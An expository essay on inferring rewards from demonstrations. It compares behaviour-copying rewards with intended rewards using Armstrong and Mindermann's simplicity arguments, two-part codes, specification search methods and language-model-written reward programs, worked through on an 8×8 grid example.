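Supervised fine-tuning trains such a model to reproduce answers written by experts, and *GFT* (2026) derives it as a special case of reinforcement learning. In that derivation, the reward is zero unless the model's own answer matches the expert's. If it matches, the reward is 1 divided by the probability the model gave to that answer, so matching a less probable answer earns a larger reward. Apart from this weighting, the reward is the list version of the copying reward, with whole answers as the entries.

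In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) derived a reward from a trained language model. Such a model computes a raw score for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. Li, Xu and colleagues treat the raw scores as Q values, which gives a reward of the form Cao and colleagues derived, with γ = 1 and V calculated from the same scores. Over a complete answer, the V terms cancel except for one that depends only on the prompt, so the total reward is the log probability of the answer plus that term. Among answers to the same prompt, those the model was more likely to write therefore score higher.

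This reward is surprisingly good at picking the better of two answers. When taken from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model already tuned to follow instructions, it agreed with the labels in RM-Bench, a test for reward models, 70.2 percent of the time. The best of four reward models trained for the purpose reached 70.1 percent, and the best alternative without extra training reached 64.6 percent. But the reward's accuracy varied widely. It chose correctly in 91.2 percent of safety comparisons but only 53.2 percent of those about code. On the benchmark's hard comparisons, it scored 49.4 percent, about the same as random guessing.

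Li, Xu and colleagues then used the reward to train a model on mathematics problems. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a reward taken from its own frozen copy raised its average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8 percent. Cao and colleagues' formula suggests an explanation for the gain. An agent that maximized this reward together with the matching bonus for randomizing would reproduce the original model. Li, Xu and colleagues' theory leaves out the bonus during training, so the model concentrates on answers to which it already gave high probability and makes fewer random errors. They prove that its shortfall from the expert then grows at most in proportion to the length of the answer, whereas the bound for plain imitation grows with the square of the length. They also conclude that repeating the procedure gains nothing, because the improved model is already optimal for its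 own reward. They warn that a model with biases from its training data might amplify them by rewarding itself for false or harmful answers that match the patterns it has learned.

Maximizing log probability also favors short answers. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so an extra token can never raise the total, much as a reward of −1 per move favors short walks on the grid. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) deal with this by subtracting the log probability that the same model gave each token halfway through fine-tuning. The difference can be positive or negative, and it rewards what the model learned in the second half of its training. In one example, they changed a correct calculation of overtime pay to multiply by 2.2 instead of 1.2, and the reward dropped at the wrong digit. Further training with this reward, on the same 100,000 demonstrations, improved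 on supervised fine-tuning across four models.

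## Why the copying reward is never much longer than the intended one

A copying reward has to contain the demonstrator's policy, but a program can specify that policy by stating the intended reward, which needs only a single goal cell, and having the planner compute the moves. This can be much shorter than listing a move for each of the 63 cells. A program for R_π can do this and then reward the computed moves, so it is only as long as the program for R* plus a little extra code.

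Armstrong and Mindermann applied this idea to a harder problem, in which the learner has to infer the planner as well as the reward. Their theorem is about pairs of planners and rewards, and only part of it still holds when the planner is fixed.

### Three degenerate pairs

A planner and a reward are compatible with a policy π if the planner returns π when given the reward. In *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, the first version of their paper, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) start from the observation that every reward belongs to some compatible pair, since a planner can ignore its input and return π.

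A machine that acts on its guess about the reward could have high regret, which is the gap between the value its policy achieves under the true reward and the best value any policy could achieve. If R is the reward with the largest gap G between the best and worst policies, then any policy's regret under R and its regret under −R add up to exactly G, so one of them is at least G/2. Both R and −R are compatible with the observed behavior, so no policy can guarantee a regret below half the worst possible.

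Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this result holds even when the learner prefers simple hypotheses, because three pairs that clearly miss what the demonstrator wants are among the simplest. Results of this kind usually stop holding once the learner has that preference.

| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about the demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns π whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Wants nothing, and follows π anyway |
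| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | R_π | Wants only to do what π prescribes |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −R_π | Hates doing what π prescribes, and always does what it hates |

Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* gives an example of how naturally a behavior-copying reward can arise. An agent repeatedly presses one button. If an observer presses a switch, the agent moves to a second button, and if the observer presses the switch again, it moves back. The agent may like the first button and the switch overrides its will, or it may like the second and the switch sets it free. It may also be fully rational throughout, and the switch changes which button it enjoys. This last interpretation needs no account of error or coercion, and its reward function rewards the agent for pressing whichever button it presses.

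### The theorem about pairs

The version of the paper published in 2018 builds the degenerate pairs out of six basic operations:

- attach the zero reward to a planner
- attach the greedy planner to a reward
- apply a planner to a reward, which gives a policy
- put a minus sign on both the planner and the reward
- turn a policy π into the indifferent planner that always returns π
- turn a policy π into the copying reward R_π

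(The planner −p treats any reward R as p would treat −R, so the two minus signs cancel and the behavior stays the same.)

Chains of these operations can turn any compatible pair into each of the degenerate pairs. For instance, one chain produces the greedy pair by applying the planner to the reward to get π, turning π into R_π, and attaching the greedy planner. Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language c-reasonable if none of these chains adds more than c bits to the description length of any pair.

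Proposition 7 states that in a c-reasonable language, each of the three degenerate pairs is at most c bits longer than the shortest compatible pair. The proof starts with the shortest compatible pair. One chain turns it into the indifferent pair, another into the greedy pair, and a third into the anti-greedy pair, and each chain adds at most c bits.

The result follows mostly from the definition. The theorem does not specify how large c is, so its force depends on the judgment that an ordinary language can express all six operations briefly. That seems safe enough, since each takes about a line of code. In a note introducing Armstrong's post, Rohin Shah cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to the penalties that machine learning engineers use to keep models simple, although he finds it suggestive about them.

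Proposition 8 also shows, using only sign changes, that for every compatible pair (p, R), the pair (−p, −R) is compatible and has nearly the same length. Simplicity can therefore barely separate the right pair from its exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker hand to illustrate how one action can support opposite rewards. Alice holds a full house and calls against Bob, who has been betting confidently. If she wants his money, she calls because the cards favor her. If she wants to seduce him by letting him win big, she calls because she infers from his confidence that he holds the stronger hand. Her call doesn't show which she wants. Looking at the procedure in her head might, provided we knew what its variables stood for.

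### The bound for a fixed planner

Now suppose the learner knows that the planner is perfectly rational. This rules out the indifferent and anti-greedy planners. It also rules out −R_π, because a rational planner given that reward would avoid the demonstrated actions. The copying reward still fits the demonstrations, because π is its only optimal policy. Armstrong and Mindermann's first version pairs this same reward with a fully rational planner.

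Let the planner break ties by some fixed rule, so that it returns one policy for each reward, and suppose that the intended reward produces the demonstrated policy: π = p(R*, M). Take the shortest program that outputs R* when p and M are supplied free. Then write a longer program that

1. runs the first program to get R*,
2. applies p to R* in M to get π,
3. returns 1 if the action it was asked about is π(s), and 0 otherwise.

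This is a program for R_π. Steps 2 and 3 are the same whatever the reward, the world or the demonstrator, so they add a fixed number of bits, c, and

K(R_π | p, M) ≤ K(R* | p, M) + c.

The same inequality holds for every reward R with p(R, M) = π, not just the intended reward R*, so the copying reward is within c bits of the shortest such reward. It also holds for noisy planners, such as Boltzmann or maximum entropy planners, if step 3 returns the matching log-probability reward instead of 1 or 0. The proof needs only a short procedure for turning a policy into some reward that produces it.

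In a language like Python, the added code could be as short as `int(a==p(R,M)(s))`, which is 17 characters, or 136 bits at 8 bits per character. A more compact language would need fewer bits. This addition is negligible for a large world, but on the 8×8 grid it is far more than the 6 bits that pick out the goal cell. Under the prior 2^(−K), being just 10 bits shorter makes a reward about a thousand times as probable, so the copying reward can be only slightly longer than the intended one and still be much less probable. If R* is the shortest way of producing π, a learner that compares only these two rewards should choose R*, possibly by a wide margin.

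The inequality runs in one direction only. It puts a ceiling on the length of the copying reward, and no floor under it.

### Ties, and why zero can be shorter still

On the grid, the intended reward leaves right and down tied in 49 cells, and the proof needed the planner to break those ties. If the planner always prefers right to down, the result is "right until the wall, then down" and the bound holds as stated. If the demonstrator breaks ties by whim, R* no longer determines π, and the copying program has to record the choices:

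K(R_π | p, M) ≤ K(R* | p, M) + log₂ N + c,

where N is the number of policies that are optimal for R*. With 2⁴⁹ optimal policies, the extra term is 49 bits. A learner that has seen only one walk needs less, because it can list the moves on that walk alone, and picking out one of the 3,432 shortest routes takes just under 12 bits.

The same formula explains how a constant reward can be shorter than the copying reward. The zero reward ties every move in every cell, so all 4⁶³ deterministic policies are optimal, and specifying one of them can take 126 bits. The program "return 0" contains none of those bits, so it can be shorter than R_π by as much as the length of the policy's description. The zero reward counts as an explanation only if the learner accepts ties, as sense (a) does. Under a planner that always breaks ties in favor of right, it predicts that the walker will reach the right-hand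 wall and push against it forever, which doesn't match the demonstrations. A learner could also count the bits needed to specify the missing choices as part of the length of the data's description.

### When the copying reward is strictly shorter

A person can care about things that none of their choices affect. Someone who walks to work in all weather may much prefer sun to rain, but if the weather never changes what they do, records of their walks won't show that preference. A full account of their reward has to include it, but the copying reward can leave it out.

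Suppose that a walker who reaches the goal lands in one of 64 prize rooms, chosen at random regardless of the walker's moves, and that the designer gives each room a value between 0 and 1, stated to 10 bits. If the values follow no pattern, the intended reward R* needs 640 bits to list them. Reaching the goal is still good on average, so the best moves on the grid don't change, and a copying reward can specify "right until the wall, then down" without the list. Omitting the list saves nearly 640 bits, several times the length of the 17 characters of added code, so the copying reward is shorter than R*.

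Hidden detail can come from a function of the state as well as from random outcomes. Cao and colleagues' formula leaves this function free, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this freedom comes from the model, not from any one estimation method. If the intended reward includes a complicated function of this kind, the function makes the reward longer without changing any choices.

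The shorter reward leaves out information that may start to matter when the environment changes, although Rawat and Rust cite work showing that some predictions about new environments are still correct without it.

### A biased demonstrator

R* is not always one of the candidates, though it has been so far. Suppose that from the cell just left of the goal, the walker habitually steps up, right and then down into the goal instead of stepping right. At γ = 0.9 the detour earns 0.81, while the direct step would earn 1. The designer still intends a reward of 1 for arriving and would call the detour a mistake. But a perfectly rational planner given R* would never take the detour, so a learner that assumes perfect rationality has to reject R*, however short it is.

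Other rewards can take its place. Zero still fits if ties are acceptable, and so does a copying reward with the detour written into it. "1 for arriving from above" also fits. It is hardly longer than R* and looks sensible, but it treats the walker's habit as a desire. That is a misreading unless the walker really minds entering from the left, which we can't tell from the walk.

Small errors by the expert may do little harm. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that when an expert is slightly mistaken about the objective, the learned reward transfers to new environments about as well as the expert does. An expert who is merely noisier than the learner assumes is an even easier case, because a scaled-down version of the true reward explains the behavior. But the result assumes that a single reward close to the true one explains the expert in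 every environment considered. A habit like the detour would not fit this assumption if it depends on the layout of one grid. Armstrong and Mindermann use a similar example from Evans and colleagues, in which an agent has long-term plans about where to eat but gives in whenever a donut store is nearby.

A perfect fit does not show whether this has happened. Rawat and Rust note that if the assumptions used to determine the reward are wrong, the estimate will differ from the true reward even though the model reproduces the policy exactly.

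The natural fix is to let the learner infer the bias too, but this brings back the problem of inferring pairs. Evans and colleagues did this with some success, but they allowed only six planners, all of them plausible. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) uses a looser model of how people choose between two options. The log-odds of picking the first equal the person's attention times the difference in reward, plus a default unrelated to reward. If someone picks the first option 73 percent of the time, the log-odds are about 1. With attention set to 1, that could be a reward difference of 2 and a default of −1, or a reward difference of −3 and a default of 4. Every candidate reward fits the choices with some set of defaults, and the paper concludes that neither more comparisons of the same kind nor a Bayesian prior can by itself recover what people would want on reflection.

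### Is the intended answer longer?

Proposition 7 allows the intended pair to be as short as the degenerate ones, or up to c bits shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann believe the intended pair is considerably longer, and their first attempt to prove this used a measure of short-term irrationality, B. In each state, B is the reward of the action the demonstrator takes minus the highest immediate reward available. In every state, B is 0 for the indifferent and greedy pairs and −1 for the anti-greedy pair. For a real person's actual preferences, B should vary from state to state in complicated ways, because people make mistakes and accept small losses now for larger gains later.

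A reasonable pair fixes both the policy and B. So if describing π together with B takes many more bits than describing π alone, the reasonable pair must be longer than the three degenerate ones. The proof is valid, but its conclusion depends on that condition. A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's 2018 NeurIPS paper called it a strong assumption that the paper did not justify, and asked for an upper bound on the constants involved. The reviewer still expected the central claim to hold, and raised the score after reading the authors' explanation. The published version presents the claim as Conjecture 9.

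Three arguments support the conjecture: human preferences and biases are complicated, a pair that describes them contains more information than the policy, and philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple account without finding one. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* reduces the case to the second argument: biases and preferences together contain more information than all of human behavior, so the extra information has to come from somewhere other than behavior.

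The argument does not help on the grid, because B is 0 in every cell. Under the intended reward, every move except the last earns 0, and the walker takes the last move whenever it is available. More generally, much of the information in a human planner-reward pair describes how people fall short of their own aims, and that information belongs to the planner. Once the planner is fixed and perfectly rational, no candidate reward comes with a list of biases. R* could still be longer than the copying reward if it contains details that no choice reveals, such as the values of the prize rooms.

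### Could the intended answer be the shortest?

There is a good case against the conjecture even when the planner is unknown. Proposition 7 is consistent with the intended pair being the simplest way to generate the policy. Each degenerate pair contains a description of the policy. If the shortest description is the intended planner applied to the intended reward, then each degenerate pair contains the intended pair and is slightly longer than it. A search that starts with the shortest programs would then reach the intended pair first.

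None of the three arguments for the conjecture rules this out. Showing that the intended pair is complicated isn't enough, because human behavior is complicated too, and the question is which has the longer description. The failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple account is weak evidence, since nobody has searched all short programs, and physicists haven't finished their theory either.

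The information argument is harder to assess. A pair does determine things that the policy leaves open, such as which actions were mistakes, but determining more doesn't require a longer program. For example, the shortest program that prints the first million primes probably defines a prime and stops after a million of them, and that definition also determines which larger numbers are prime. Similarly, a pair could determine both the policy and the biases and still be no longer than the shortest description of the policy.

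Degenerate pairs also exist in physics, if we treat the laws of nature as the planner, the initial conditions as the reward, and everything that ever happens as the policy. For example, the universe might have started as an empty void, under a law that simply lists all subsequent events. If the existence of such pairs showed that we cannot use simplicity to find preferences, it would seem to show that we cannot use it to find the laws of physics either, and few scientists would accept that.

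Physics needs the right division too, because scientists also ask what would have happened if things had been different, and a law that lists the actual events gives the same list for every such question. Physicists may mostly want predictions, and a degenerate pair predicts perfectly, but the same is true when the subject is a person. A learner used only to predict the walker needs no reward.

A more serious difference is that physicists can observe the same laws acting on many different starting points, while with a person we see only one planner applied to one reward. We can't give that person a different reward and watch the same planner pursue it. This seems to me the best reason to expect simplicity to work better in physics than in psychology, though it isn't proof.

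Armstrong's answer to critics of the information argument depends on whether a simple procedure can derive the biases from the policy. If one can, the intended pair could be about as short as the policy. Nobody has found such a procedure, and he counts that as evidence that none exists. This evidence is weaker than it looks. If the hypothesis is true, one simple procedure is to search for the shortest program that generates the policy and read off the planner and the reward. A blind search would find that program given its length, and even a length of a million billion bits takes only about 50 bits to state. The procedure is short to describe but infeasible to run, so the failure to produce the answer is little evidence about its length.

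Excluding the degenerate pairs by hand doesn't help much. Armstrong grants that one bit of information can rule out any particular reward, but he expects many other wrong rewards to be simpler than the right one. He argues that a designer who adds enough constraints to exclude them all has in effect written the intended reward by hand.

Another proposal is to use what people say as evidence of what they want. Someone who admits they should be exercising instead of watching television seems to reveal a gap between what they want and what they do. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, replies that talking is behavior too. One of the simplest explanations is still that the person is always rational and says such things for some other purpose, as a dishonest politician might. Adding everyone else's behavior doesn't change this. He hopes that a few labeled examples of biases and preferences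 would teach a learner to read psychology papers and fiction as evidence about what people want, but he also describes a pessimistic case where biases and preferences are too entangled for a few examples to separate.

Even a defender of simplicity should concede that the hypothesis has a weakness, because the shortest program that generates a person's behavior may not divide into a planner and a reward. It might describe a brain with many interacting parts, and someone would still have to decide which parts count as what the person wants.

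There is less to dispute when the planner is fixed. On a grid full of obstacles, "1 on arrival" may well be the shortest reward that produces the right moves, in which case R* is shorter than the copying reward by at most c bits. In the prize rooms example, R* is hundreds of bits longer, and in the biased walker example it isn't a candidate.

### Charging for running time

The copying reward looks wasteful to compute. To choose a move, a greedy planner asks for the reward of each of the four actions, and R_π runs the whole policy each time to answer. A learner that penalized slow programs as well as long ones might therefore reject it. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such penalties:

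Kt = length of p + length of R + log(running time)

KT = length of p + length of R + running time

where the running time is that of the planner applied to the reward.

Neither penalty counts against pairing the indifferent planner with the zero reward. That planner doesn't use the reward, so the pair runs about as fast as the policy itself.

The greedy pair needs the extra assumption that the planner receives the reward's source code, not just its outputs. The greedy planner can then be modified to first check whether this code has the form "run a policy, and return 1 if the action matches". If it does, the planner runs the policy once and takes the resulting action. Otherwise it proceeds as usual. Its choices are the same as before, but the pair now takes hardly longer to run than the policy. The same trick works for the anti-greedy pair.

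Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward fails, because the greedy pair has a very simple planner and the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a pair that combines the indifferent pair in some states with the greedy pair in the rest could still meet that requirement.

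The trick isn't available when the planner's code is fixed, so a time penalty can have a larger effect there, though under Kt it is still small. A rational planner on the grid may evaluate all 252 rewards, one for each of four moves in 63 cells. If the copying program recomputes the whole policy from R* each time, the planning takes about 253 rounds instead of one, which adds 8 bits with a base-2 logarithm. If the program stores the policy after the first round, the planning takes two rounds and the penalty is 1 bit.

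KT complexity counts each step of computation as much as a bit of program, so a second round of planning could add more than everything else combined. The copying reward would then have lower complexity if it listed the policy's moves directly, at 2 bits per cell. That takes 126 bits on the 8×8 grid and 32,766 bits on a 128×128 grid, where the intended reward needs only 14 bits for its goal cell. If obstacles prevent the policy from having a short description that also runs quickly, KT can favor R* over the copying reward by a wide margin. The time penalty doesn't affect the zero reward, which takes no time to compute.

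## Charging for the demonstrations as well as the reward

The zero reward takes almost no bits to state and almost no computation, but it contains no information about the walk. The two-part code penalizes this by counting the bits needed to describe the demonstrations as well as the reward. A longer reward is then justified only if it shortens the record of what the demonstrator did by at least as many bits as it adds.

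### From probabilities to bits

The number of bits needed to encode the data depends on the planner. A perfectly rational planner that breaks ties by a fixed rule gives every walk a probability of 1 or 0, so the data takes either zero bits or infinitely many. A noisily rational planner gives every move a nonzero probability, so each move takes a finite number of bits, such as one bit at a probability of 1/2 and two bits at 1/4. The total for a walk is the sum of the bits for its moves.

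The calculation is easy with the maximum entropy planner. Gleave and Toyer prove that when each move has only one possible outcome, the probability of a whole walk is proportional to the exponential of its return. Walks with equal returns are therefore equally probable. As the walker becomes more rational, nearly all of the probability is split equally among the walks with the highest return. In the limit, if N walks tie for the highest return, recording one of them takes log₂ N bits.

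Suppose the walker on the 8×8 grid has exactly 14 moves and there is no discounting. The totals below count only the bits that specify a goal or a move, not fixed overheads such as the code that checks whether the walker has arrived.

- **Zero reward.** It takes 0 bits to state. All 4¹⁴ sequences of moves are equally good, so recording the walk takes 28 bits.
- **Goal reward.** Picking out the goal cell takes 6 bits. The best walks are the 3,432 shortest routes, so recording one of them takes 11.7 bits, for a total of 17.7.
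- **Listed copy.** Listing 14 moves at 2 bits each takes 28 bits. The demonstrated walk is then the only best one, so recording it takes 0 bits.

The goal has the shortest total code, by 10.3 bits. The codes for the zero reward and the listed copy are the same length because both contain the full raw record, the first in its data part and the second in its reward part. Neither code uses the fact that the walk heads for a corner.

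A lead of 10 bits is small next to overheads like the 136 bits of added Python code in the previous section, but the lead grows with the grid. On a 128×128 grid, a shortest walk has 254 moves, and listing them takes 508 bits. The goal reward takes 14 bits and the choice of route takes 249.7 bits, for a total about 244 bits shorter than the list.

A more efficient copying program is harder to beat. The walk uses only two of the four directions, so a list of moves can encode the pair in 2.6 bits and each move in one bit, for a total of 16.6 bits, 1.1 fewer than the goal reward. Another copying program could compute the shortest routes from the goal cell and then pick out the demonstrated one, which takes 17.7 bits, the same as the goal reward. Both programs need extra code, and with a single demonstration that code is their only disadvantage.

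The result also depends on how rational the walker is. With the Boltzmann planner at γ = 0.9 and β = 10, a walk along the top and right edges takes 18.9 bits to record under the goal reward, and a staircase through the middle takes 20.2. Both totals are still lower than the listed copy's, but by only 3.1 and 1.8 bits. As β approaches zero, the goal reward stops predicting anything and its total rises to 34 bits, 6 more than the zero reward's.

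### The same walk again

If the demonstrator crosses the grid twice by the same route, the goal reward still takes 6 bits, but each walk takes 11.7 bits to record, for a total of 29.5. The listed copy already contains the route, so it stays at 28 bits and is now the shorter explanation.

| Reward | One walk | Same walk twice | Same walk ten times | Two different walks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 28 | 56 | 280 | 56 |
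| Goal | 17.7 | 29.5 | 123.4 | 29.5 |
| Listed copy | 28 | 28 | 28 | 58 |

Under the goal reward, the planner picks a shortest route afresh each time, so the chance of repeating the first route is 1 in 3,432. A real walker may repeat it out of habit, or because they never thought about the alternatives. The fixed planner can't represent a habit, and only the reward can be adjusted, so the explanation treats the habit as a desire to make those 14 moves.

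Overheads delay this result but don't prevent it. Suppose the copy that computes the shortest routes and picks one needs 136 bits of extra code. Each repetition adds 11.7 bits to the goal's total and nothing to the copy's, so the copy's total becomes the smaller one at the thirteenth identical walk. Someone who drives to work the same way every day makes thirteen identical trips in under three weeks.

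More data usually helps a learner that uses a two-part code, because the fixed number of bits needed to state the right hypothesis matters less as data accumulates. Here, more data of the wrong sort makes the learner confident in the wrong reward. The code is working correctly, because the walks contain a regularity that the goal reward leaves out. If the planner chose one shortest route and stuck to it, 17.7 bits would be enough to explain any number of identical walks, with the intended reward unchanged. But a learner allowed to adjust its planner in this way is inferring part of the planner along with the reward.

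*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) models an agent's behavior without separating it into a fixed planner and a set of goals to infer. Its method, ROTE, has a language model write candidate programs for the behavior, including any habits and scripts, and weights each program by its prior probability and by how well it predicts the observed actions. These programs are useful for predicting what the commuter will do, but they don't identify where the commuter would want to go if the road closed.

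### Different walks

Varied demonstrations have the opposite effect. Suppose one walk follows the top and right edges and another follows the left and bottom edges. Both routes are equally good under the goal reward, so its total is again 29.5 bits. The listed copy marks 28 moves, which takes 56 bits. It also leaves the planner two equally good moves in the starting corner, so each walk takes one more bit to record, for a total of 58 bits. The gap between the two totals has grown from 10.3 bits to 28.5. The more compact list, with one bit per move, now takes 32.6 bits, which is also more than the goal reward takes.

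The goal reward's lead over rewards that copy the behavior stops growing at 246 bits. A table with one bit for each of the four moves in 63 cells takes 252 bits, and it can mark every move that lies on a shortest route. The best walks under that reward are the same 3,432 routes as under the goal reward, so each further walk adds 11.7 bits to both totals. A lead of 246 bits still makes the copy extremely improbable if the overheads are similar. The goal reward's lead over the zero reward keeps growing, by 16.3 bits with each further walk.

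The number of demonstrations matters less than what they have in common. If the walks share only their destination, the combined description of the reward and the demonstrations is shortest when the reward specifies just the destination. If they also share their route, then with enough demonstrations, adding the route to the reward makes the combined description shorter.

### Scoring a task by information gain

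Marcell Vazquez-Chanlatte and various coauthors have applied these ideas to tasks that are either done or not done. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2017), Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues define a task as a set of acceptable trajectories. The reward is 1 if the whole trajectory belongs to the set and 0 otherwise, so it can depend on the order of events, as in "dry off before recharging".

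Their score compares two numbers. One is the fraction of demonstrations that accomplish the task, p. The other is the probability that someone acting at random would accomplish it, q. The score is the information gain between them, multiplied by the number of demonstrations:

p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

A task scores zero if p is less than q, because the demonstrator should do at least as well as chance. Without that condition, a task and its opposite would get the same score, much as the planner and reward in the previous section could both change sign.

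The task "true", which accepts every trajectory, is the constant reward in this setting. Demonstrators always accomplish it, but so does anyone acting at random, so p and q both equal 1 and the score is zero.

When every demonstration succeeds, the formula reduces to log(1/q), where q is the chance that a random walker succeeds. On the grid, a random walker has 3,432 chances in 4¹⁴ of reaching the goal in 14 moves, so the goal scores 16.3 bits with logarithms to base 2. This means that recording the walk takes 16.3 fewer bits with the goal reward than with the zero reward. The task "make exactly these 14 moves" scores 28 bits, because a random walker has only one chance in 4¹⁴ of making them. The copy scores higher than the goal because the score counts the bits saved in recording the walk but not the bits needed to describe the task.

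Their Theorem 1 generalizes this. If a series of tasks, each contained in the next, all accept the same demonstrations, the narrowest gets the highest score. This is because removing trajectories from a task can't make it easier to accomplish at random, and lowering q never reduces the score while p stays the same. If the candidates include the task "do exactly what the demonstrator did", no broader task that fits all the demonstrations can beat it. Repeating a demonstration doesn't affect the ranking, because it multiplies every such task's score by the same factor.

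The set of candidate rules therefore has to exclude those that just copy the demonstrations, as it did in the experiment. A robot on a colored grid started with the rules that it should reach a yellow recharging tile and avoid red lava. A human gave five demonstrations to convey a further rule, that after stepping in blue water the robot should dry off on a brown tile before recharging. The researchers generated 930 candidate rules from a small grammar that could refer to the four colors and to simple relations in time, such as whether something had always held or had held since some event. These rules can't refer to a particular cell or move, and they are too short to list the steps of a path.

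The search used the theorem to skip any candidate that was broader than another but accepted no more demonstrations, so it computed the chance of random success for only 172 of the 930 candidates. It took about 95 seconds and returned exactly the intended rule.

That is an encouraging result on one small grid, but the method did not directly favor short rules. It treats all the candidates as equally plausible beforehand, which amounts to giving each the same 9.9-bit penalty. The grammar took the place of a length penalty, and the researchers wrote it with colors that make the intended rule easy to state.

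A follow-up, *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019), shows how much the planner matters. In one example, an agent tried to reach a yellow tile and failed because wind blew it off course. The earlier method in effect assumed that the agent could foresee the wind, and it ranked "true", the equivalent of the constant reward, above the actual task and two parts of that task. With a planner that allowed for unforeseen slips, the actual task became more than three times as likely as "true" or either of the two parts.

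They also tested six varied demonstrations of the full task, which combined the rules about lava, recharging and drying off. One of the six failed because the agent kept slipping. The demonstrations were about 160,000 times as probable under the full task as under the runner-up, which left out the lava rule. That advantage equals 17 bits, so under a two-part code, adding the lava rule would shorten the total description if the rule took fewer than 17 bits to state. Two of the three rules did worse alone than no rule. The comparison covered only eight candidates, none of which was a behavior-copying reward. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia say good prior probabilities are essential to avoid overfitting.

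### Searching with the full two-part code

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, added the missing charge for length. Their method, DISS, looks for the task φ with the lowest energy:

U(φ) = size(φ) + θ · surprise(φ).

The size is the number of bits in an encoding of the task. The surprise is minus the natural logarithm of the demonstrations' probability under a maximum entropy planner pursuing φ, and it is weighted by θ. Because the surprise is in nats, an exact two-part code would use θ = 1.44 to convert it to bits. The researchers used θ = 1, which counts the demonstrations somewhat less than an exact code would.

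On the 8×8 grid, with everything in bits so that θ = 1 is the exact code, one walk gives totals of 28θ for the zero reward, 6 + 11.7θ for the goal and 28 for the listed copy. The goal has the lowest total when θ is between 0.37 and 1.87. Below that range the data counts for so little that the zero reward wins, and above it the copy wins. Repeating the walk has the same effect as increasing θ, so the upper limit falls to 0.94 with two identical walks and to 0.19 with ten. A designer who expected repetition could set θ lower, but for any positive θ, the copy wins after enough repetitions.

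DISS represents a task as a finite automaton, a small machine that reads the colors of the visited tiles one by one and ends in an accepting or rejecting state. There are infinitely many automata, so the method needs guidance about which to try. It repeats three steps:

1. It proposes a small automaton that is consistent with a list of trajectories labeled as successes or failures. The list starts out empty.
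2. It uses the planner to find a trajectory whose label, if switched, would make the demonstrations less surprising.
3. It adds that trajectory to the list with the switched label.

Suppose the current guess is "reach the yellow tile", and the demonstrator didn't take an available shortcut to the tile. That choice would be surprising if the shortcut counted as a success, so the method labels the shortcut a failure. The next automaton has to reject it, perhaps because it crosses lava.

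The researchers tested DISS on the rules about lava, water and recharging, with a wind that pushed the agent down one move in 32. In one experiment, the learner had to infer all the rules from two complete demonstrations. In the first demonstration, the agent went straight to the recharging tile. In the second, it slipped into the water and made a detour to dry off. In the other experiment, the learner already knew the rules about lava and recharging and saw only an unfinished version of the detour. DISS found a probable automaton within six iterations in the easier experiment. In both experiments, it found lower energies than two baselines, one of which tried automata in order of size, and it learned that the agent must dry off before recharging.

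Success from one or two demonstrations suggests that charging for both parts can work when the demonstrations include something informative, such as a detour. But the automata didn't match the intended task exactly. They differed in how they treated some color sequences that the agent could not realistically produce on that grid, and many of the variants had exactly the same energy. The researchers regard this as a fundamental limit of demonstrations, since watching an agent in a world without lava can't teach anyone that it should avoid lava.

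The experiments also left little detail for a behavior-copying reward to copy. The automata read colors rather than cells or moves, and the researchers deleted white tiles and merged repeated colors before looking for an automaton. A 14-move walk might be reduced to "blue, brown, yellow".

A later version, *L*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024), added a language model. It gave the open model Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct a description of the task and asked whether particular sequences of colors were acceptable. The model could answer yes, no or unsure. Without these answers, the search never found an automaton with energy as low as the true task's. With them, it often did. Many of these runs recovered the true automaton exactly, and others ended with variants that were almost indistinguishable from the true task on that grid. The two-part code ranked the true task above everything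 the search found without the model, so the failure in those runs was due to the search rather than the code.

Even when the language model's description included every rule, the search still needed 5 to 15 rounds of analyzing the demonstrations to find a good automaton.

### Rewards written as programs

Language models can also write the reward itself. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) describes several systems that do this, most of which start from a description of the task. One of them, ELEMENTAL, has a model write features and then uses IRL to combine them. According to the survey, the reward may be precise and still not match the intended behavior when the variables available to the program miss an important aspect of the task.

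*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) removed the description and used a language model to infer the reward from demonstrations alone. The model receives expert trajectories alongside random ones and writes Python programs that should give high values to the expert's states and low values to the others. An evolutionary search keeps the best programs, and the model revises them using examples of states they scored incorrectly.

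In BabyAI, a set of simulated rooms where an agent follows instructions such as "open the red door", the programs needed only eight expert trajectories per task to separate expert states from random ones perfectly in new trajectories. An agent trained on a single inferred reward program for many tasks succeeded 92 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for an agent trained on the true reward. GAIL, the imitation method from the SQIL experiments, reached 31 percent with 2,000 expert trajectories per task.

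GRACE's score has no term for length, and the programs aren't especially short. The one for setting a timer on an Android phone runs to about 220 lines. The preference for sensible rewards probably comes from the language model, which has learned from human code what programs usually look like. One can think of this as a change of programming language. If a program's length is defined as minus the logarithm of the probability that the model would write it, a reward about doors and keys is short, and a list of arbitrary states is long. The invariance theorem permits this choice of language, and for small rewards the choice can determine which one is shortest. Testing on new room layouts also disfavors rewards that copy the demonstrations, because a list of the states in eight trajectories would not recognize success in an unfamiliar room.

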